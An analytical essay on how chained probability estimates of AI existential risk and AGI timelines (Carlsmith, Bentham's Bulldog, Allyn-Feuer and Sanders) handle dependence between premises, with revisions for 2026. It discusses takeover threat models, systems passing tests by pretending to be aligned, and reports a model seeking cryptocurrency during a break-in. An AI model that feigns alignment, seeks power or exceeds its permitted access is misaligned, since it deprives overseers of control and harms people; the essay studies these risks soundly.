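Premise 1, that people can build APS systems by 2070, gets 65%, which isn't conditional on any earlier premise. Premise 2, that there are strong incentives to build them, gets 80%. Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 is that companies might get what they want from collections of specialized systems, or from neural networks that don't plan in the relevant sense. Learning that APS systems are feasible doesn't resolve that doubt, so conditioning on premise 1 matters little here.

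Carlsmith's 40% estimate for premise 3 already accounts for a good deal of caution. The premise counts only misaligned systems that still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expects public backlash, regulation and legal liability to make doubtful systems less attractive, and ordinary tests to reveal many problems before release. He is also unsure how often a system could pass by pretending to be aligned, since people will be watching for this. Lowering the probability of a later premise for the same reasons would count them twice.

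He may have done this himself. Premise 4, that deployed systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage, gets 65%, a number he raised a lot because of premises 2 and 3. He gives three reasons for the other 35%:

- People may respond adequately to warning shots.
- The misaligned systems may have limited abilities or short-term goals.
- Developers have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes, including market pressure and regulation.

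The last reason overlaps with his reasons for doubting premise 3. If premise 3 is true, market pressure and regulation have already failed to make the misaligned systems unattractive, so they should count for less as reasons to doubt premise 4. Raising the probability of premise 4 from 65% to 75% to allow for this would raise the final estimate from 5.1% to 5.9%.

Carlsmith gives 40% to premise 5, that the power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone. He thinks a world that has suffered the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is in a dire position but might still respond effectively. That damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and more than the roughly $770 billion he cites for Chernobyl, which slowed reactor construction. The 40% therefore already accounts for a substantial public response.

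The estimate for premise 5 may not fully account for what premise 4 implies about the public. If premise 4 is true, people have probably already seen smaller warnings and failed to act on them well enough, which makes them more likely to fail the next time. Suppose, as an invented example, that society is equally likely to be responsive or unresponsive. Premise 4 has a 45% chance in a responsive society and an 85% chance in an unresponsive one, which averages to 65%. Premise 5 has chances of 25% and 55%, which average to 40%. If premise 4 is true, the probability that society is unresponsive rises from 50% to 65%, and the probability of premise 5 rises to 45%. The final estimate would then be 5.7%, so even fairly large differences between the societies make only a small correction.

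The number of developers could cause a larger error. The forecaster Eli Lifland argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's framing leads readers to underestimate the risk, because they ask how likely some particular systems are to disempower humanity when they should ask how likely people are to reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems. If that state is hard to reach, very high probabilities for the premises may be right even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith replied that he could have put more stress on the need for such a state, but that estimating the chance of a good outcome would bring in misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

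Premise 6, that the disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, gets 95%. It can't rise much, and lowering it to 80% would only reduce the result to 4.3%.

### One doubt spread over several premises

Carlsmith also had two doubts about the argument as a whole. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he talked to about AI were already worried about it. He tried to allow for these doubts in the probabilities he gave the premises.

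Lowering each premise's probability for the same reason can count one doubt several times. Suppose he lowered each of the first five numbers by a tenth because the whole picture might be wrong. Together, those reductions lower the product by 41%. But a 10% chance that the whole picture is wrong should lower it by only 10%, which would have made his estimate 7.8% instead of 5.1%. If the first few premises came true, most of the reason for the general doubt would be gone, so the later numbers shouldn't include it in full.

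Carlsmith didn't describe how he made the adjustment, so its size is unknown. Its direction is clearer, because a doubt about the whole argument affects every premise in the same way.

### How much premises 4 and 5 matter

Most of the uncertainty about dependence concerns premises 4 and 5, because both are more likely if alignment is hard, but warnings and disasters may make them less likely. The table changes only these two of Carlsmith's six numbers.

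| What the forecaster believes | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment makes damage likely and correction difficult | 80% | 60% | 9.5% |
| Carlsmith's numbers | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Hard alignment makes damage likely, but the damage brings a strong response | 80% | 30% | 4.7% |
| People respond well both before and after the damage | 45% | 30% | 2.7% |

The result changes by a factor of nearly two if both numbers are wrong in the same direction, but the errors almost cancel if they are wrong in opposite directions. The 2.7% figure is right only if warnings have considerably more effect than they did in 2026, when they led to better containment and short pauses but no binding limits on development. The 9.5% figure requires that people have less than an even chance of regaining control after a trillion-dollar disaster. The nuclear record doesn't rule that out,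 since countries reacted very unevenly to Chernobyl.

Carlsmith got a range of 1% to 40% by setting all the inputs low or all of them high, as would happen if one underlying view determined them all. That range is much wider than the one in the table. He also sampled values for the premises, which narrowed the range somewhat, but he noted that sampling misses some correlations.

The high end of the range affects the average more than the low end does. Suppose someone assigns an 80% chance to Carlsmith's central estimate being right, 10% to the 40% figure, and 10% to the 1% figure. The average is 8.2%. The high figure adds about 3.5 percentage points to the central estimate, and the low one subtracts less than half a point.

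### The three-premise version

Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument, with premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, is only a weak check on these problems, because he chose its numbers to match the longer version. The shorter version drops the premise about strong incentives, so it covers every future that the longer one covers and some others. Its result should be at least as high, but it is 4.6% instead of 5.1%. To match the longer version, the final 20% would have to be at least 22.6%. The gap is small, and both results round to the 5% that Carlsmith reported. Conditioning slightly too little on alignment being hard would produce a gap in this direction, but rounding could explain it equally well.

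Other people's estimates are much higher for reasons other than the number of premises. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk is at least 5% but called that figure "much too low". He merged the argument into three premises and gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Most of the difference comes from his higher probabilities that alignment is hard and that people will fail to cope.

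### What if premises 1 and 2 have come true?

By late 2026, premises 1 and 2 both look true. Astra's hacking skills seem to meet the capability condition for APS systems. Claude Mythos 5's search for cryptocurrency during its break-in shows planning and some grasp of how money could help it finish a task. Companies are competing to build more capable agents. Someone could still argue that these systems don't understand power broadly enough to count as APS systems, but the case for treating both premises as settled is strong.

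Carlsmith's other numbers then imply a risk of:

40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%

If he conditioned those numbers correctly, learning only that premises 1 and 2 are true shouldn't change them. But people have learned more than that since 2021, and some of it should change the numbers even if they were perfect then.

The most important news is how early APS systems might arrive. The 40% for premise 3 covers futures in which they arrive as late as 2070, and Carlsmith noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, but researchers have had about five so far. An early arrival also leaves more time for things to go wrong before 2070. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of great damage each year, the chance of that damage happening before 2070 rises from 64% to 89% if people start using APS systems in 2027 instead of 2050.

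People have also learned that developers build the systems with machine learning that rewards measurable behavior without directly controlling a system's objectives. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be especially difficult with such methods. The incidents of 2026 are further evidence for premise 3, because they involved models that companies found attractive enough to deploy. The companies' responses are weak evidence against premises 4 and 5.

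Suppose all this raises the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 60%. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk is 14.8%. If people also prove better at correcting failures than Carlsmith expected, and the probability of premise 5 drops from 40% to 25%, the risk falls to 9.3%.

Neither change would show that Carlsmith under-conditioned in 2021. To test that, someone would have had to ask him then what he would believe if APS systems arrived by 2026, through current methods and with incidents like these. Only a difference between his answer and his current view would suggest under-conditioning, and nobody recorded an answer.

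The best available evidence is his May 2022 revision, which put the overall risk above 10%. If he left premises 1 and 2 at 65% and 80%, the product of the other four must have been more than 19%. If he raised premise 2 to 95%, it must have been more than 16%, and if he also raised premise 1 to 80%, more than 13%. All three figures are above the 9.9% that his original numbers give. So by May 2022, years before the events of 2026, he probably thought a world with APS systems was more dangerous than his 2021 numbers implied.

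New evidence about AI and his reviewers' comments might each explain part of that revision, but it still suggests that 9.9% is too low by Carlsmith's own later standards. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he wrote that AI has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, and that working through the most promising alignment plan in detail had made him more pessimistic. The double-digit figure has no 2070 deadline and doesn't require the six premises, so it is about as consistent with 9.9% as with 20%.

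### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

In 2025, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He found the danger serious but rejected their near-certainty. He named five things that could prevent catastrophe and estimated the probability that each would work if the earlier ones failed.

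| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| Even superintelligent AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Catastrophe requires all five safeguards to fail, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%. This estimate is too low if the failures tend to happen together and the probabilities don't fully reflect that.

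The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. In a long reply, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the blogger's defense: "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". The blogger also thought his estimate differed from Silver's forecast about Trump, because Trump would very probably pass the remaining stages if he passed the first few, while it is still far from certain that everyone dies if AI turns out misaligned and nobody notices in time.

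The blogger's numbers support part of this defense. If ordinary training is enough to align an AI, better methods would almost certainly be enough too. Better methods would then succeed in nearly all of the 70% of cases where ordinary training works and in 70% of the rest, or about 91% overall, so their marginal probability of failure is only about 9%. The blogger used 30%, the probability that better methods fail given that ordinary training has failed. If he had forgotten to condition, he would have used 9%, and his final result would have been 0.8% instead of 2.6%.

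### Harms's objections

Harms doubts that the blogger moved far enough. The blogger's stage for better alignment methods matters only if ordinary training has failed. Yet the methods he hopes for include using reinforcement learning to shape an AI's drives and training it in many environments, which ordinary training already does. Harms calls this double counting. He would rather merge the two stages and give the merged one a 91% chance of success, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged but makes it obvious how much the estimate relies on alignment being solvable. In a later correction, he accepted that the blogger may have meant the first stage to cover all ordinary alignment methods, not just training on human ratings. That would make the overlap larger, because more of the familiar methods would have failed before the next stage begins.

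Better methods also have to be ready in time, and developers have to use them in every AI that matters. If a safe system costs more or performs worse than a risky one, competition may stop developers from choosing it.

Harms objects more strongly to the 60% chance of a shutdown. For near misses to save humanity, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms points out that if each step has an 80% chance, all five happen only about a third of the time.

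That calculation has the weakness that Harms criticizes elsewhere. The five events are probably positively dependent, since a more frightening incident is easier to notice and gives people more reason to unite. If the 80% figures are marginal probabilities, the chance that all five events happen could be anywhere up to 80%. If they are conditional, multiplying them to get 33% is correct, but 80% may be too low for the later events. An overall chance of 60% requires an average conditional probability of about 90%, which is optimistic but not absurd.

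A better reason to doubt the 60% is that near misses would come only after alignment had failed twice. The blogger's hopes for solving alignment include interpretability research, simulated opportunities to misbehave and monitoring of a model's written reasoning, which are also ways of noticing a dangerous system. If alignment failed because these tools didn't detect the problem, people are less likely to get a clear warning. If the tools revealed the problem but nobody could fix it, people will have plenty of warning. If the two cases are equally likely, and people shut the AI down 20% of the time in the first and 80% in the second, the chance of a shutdown is 50% and the overall risk is 3.2%.

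Harms also thinks a warning could backfire by starting a race between state projects.

The blogger also took "the outside view on each step", meaning that he treated general uncertainty as a reason to doubt every step. This spreads one doubt over several premises. Harms illustrates the problem with an example that instead overstates the risk. Suppose someone estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI year by year for a century, and 99% feels reasonable for each year. Multiplying the yearly estimates implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. But if people had survived until 2092, they would probably have learned to live safely with AI, so their chance of surviving 2093 should be much higher than 99%.

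### Which correction is larger?

Changing a single number can double or halve the 2.6%. If better alignment methods fail 60% of the time instead of 30%, the risk is 5.2%. If the chance of a shutdown is 80% instead of 60%, the risk is 1.3%. If both changes are right, they cancel and the risk is 2.6% again.

The first change is easier to defend. If ordinary training fails, its failure is direct evidence that alignment is hard, and many of the better methods extend ordinary training. A shutdown chance of 80% would require the five events Harms lists to average nearly 96% each. Elsewhere, the blogger described the chance that people would respond with a ban as roughly even. His estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although his low starting figure for alignment failure affects the result more than dependence does.

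Harms suggests replacing the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligent AI, perhaps because of a warning, or they might build it and be fine. This would stop an author from counting a ban as evidence that the technology is safe. Without the possibility of a shutdown, the blogger's numbers imply a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2% chance of catastrophe once someone builds such AI. Harms thinks anyone who puts this chance below 5% is overconfident or uninformed, so part of the disagreement between Harms and the blogger is about whether people will stop in time.

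The list of five also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. One hostile system might succeed even if most are aligned, for instance by threatening people with a weapon that could kill all life. People might also gradually lose influence to AI systems that outcompete them. The blogger considered misuse and other routes separately and gave them about 8%. These omissions make 2.6% too low as an estimate of all AI risk, but they don't result from treating the premises as independent.

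### A ten-step forecast of when AI will arrive

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses an even longer chain. It estimates the chance of transformative AGI by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, rather than the risk of catastrophe. The forecast is useful here because it carefully tries to make each of its ten probabilities conditional on the earlier ones, and because events since 2023 bear on several of them. Anyone who used it as the first premise in a risk estimate would get a very low risk by 2043, however dangerous the AI was.

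Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting competitions. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%.

| Step by 2043 | Probability given earlier steps | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | Much more likely, since agents already do many kinds of computer work |
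| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | More likely, since developers train models on many simulated tasks at once |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Unsettled for AI that can do nearly everything |
| People build cheap, capable robots | 60% | Robots are still well behind software |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | More likely, given how fast companies are building data centers |
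| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Governments have proposed limits but haven't stopped development |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Incidents have caused pauses of days or weeks |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | Too early to judge |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Too early to judge |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | Too early to judge |

The ten numbers multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that a framework like this is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps of about 58% each would give the same product. Ten steps of 79% would give 10%, and ten steps of 92% would give about 45%, the judges' upper figure. So raising the typical step by about 21 percentage points can make the whole chain 25 times as likely.

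They considered whether they had stayed too close to unconditional probabilities, and concluded that they hadn't. They included positive dependencies, expecting that in a world on course for transformative AGI, companies would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, and chips would be much cheaper and more efficient. They also included negative dependencies, expecting more risk of regulation, war and engineered pandemics because cheap AGI would threaten people's jobs and rival countries' security.

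### A shared cause in the ten steps

The estimate may still understate one positive dependence. The cost of running transformative AGI and the number of chips people would have to make both depend on how much computation the AGI needs.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that transformative AGI will need between a ten-thousandth of the human brain's computation and ten thousand times as much. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by at most a factor of about 100. Computers would then still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient, so AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation or less. A bell curve fitted to their 80% range gives that about a 17% chance, close to their estimate of 16%.

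If running the AI costs under $25 an hour, it almost certainly needs little computation, and therefore fewer chips. According to the paper, meeting a small need for chips would be easy, while meeting a very large one would be nearly impossible. The chance that chip production grows enough should therefore rise sharply once the cost step is true.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" puts the chance that chip and power production grows enough at 46%, given the earlier steps, and describes the unconditional probability as substantially lower. The 46% therefore already allows for some dependence between steps, but an invented example shows how much higher it might be. Suppose transformative AGI has a 20% chance of needing little computation and an 80% chance of needing a lot. It becomes cheap enough 70% of the time in the first case and 2.5% in the second, which averages to the paper's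 16%. Production grows enough 90% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second, which averages to 30%. If the AI is cheap enough, there is an 87.5% chance that it needs little computation, so production grows enough 81% of the time. Replacing 46% with 81% raises the paper's forecast from 0.4% to 0.7%.

The last five steps, which are about avoiding derailments, together have a 38% chance of going well. But if people have already invented the algorithms, built the robots and made enough chips by 2043, no war or depression stopped them. Most derailments would then be impossible or too late to matter, although a government could still forbid companies to use the technology.

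The 38% is right only if the first five numbers assume that nothing derails progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that some steps, such as chip production and derailments, might make more sense in a different order. If the first five numbers already allow for derailments, multiplying by 38% counts them twice. Removing the last five steps gives 1.1%, and correcting the chip step as well gives 1.9%. Dependence alone could make the forecast nearly five times too low.

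### What late 2026 does to the forecast

The deadline is still 16 years away, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but we can adjust it for recent progress. Suppose that progress raises the algorithm step from 60% to 95% and the learning step from 40% to 80%. With the other eight numbers unchanged, the forecast becomes 1.3%, still far below the contest judges' range.

But existing agents run on existing chips, and customers find them worth paying for. That is some evidence that transformative AGI will need less computation than the brain comparison suggested. If this evidence raises the cost step to 50% and the production step to 80%, the forecast becomes 6.9%, about 17 times the original. All these revisions are illustrative. Changing only the first two steps roughly triples the forecast. Letting the same evidence also raise the cost and production steps multiplies it by more than five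 again, so the shared cause matters more than the direct progress.

This shows how a long chain can understate a probability if an author later updates only the steps that are directly in the news. It doesn't prove that the original 16% was badly conditioned, because that estimate assumed that people would invent the algorithms, but not that they would get so far by 2026 on chips of the current kind. As with Carlsmith, the way the early steps came true is evidence, in addition to the fact that they did.

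The estimates for robots and political derailments still keep the revised forecast low. Someone who expects more regulation as AI takes over people's work could reasonably lower the 70% for the regulation step. Lowering it to 35% would reduce the forecast from 6.9% to 3.4%.

### The estimates compared

The table covers only errors from how each estimate handles dependence between premises. It doesn't account for routes to catastrophe that an estimate left out, or for events since it was made. The error sizes are rough judgments based on the calculations above.

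| Estimate | Stated number | Dependence already included | Likely direction of the remaining error | Plausible size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 | Positive: strong incentives and hard alignment make deployment and damage more likely. Negative: tests, liability and responses to warnings make them less likely. | Too low | Up to a factor of 2 |
| Bentham's Bulldog (2025) | 2.6% risk from misaligned AI, with no deadline | Positive: if ordinary training fails, better methods are less likely to work. Negative: near misses may lead to a shutdown. | Too low | Up to a factor of 2 |
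| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) | 0.4% chance that transformative AGI arrives by 2043 | Positive: progress in AI speeds up chip and power production. Negative: it makes regulation and war more likely. | Too low | A factor of 2 to 5 |
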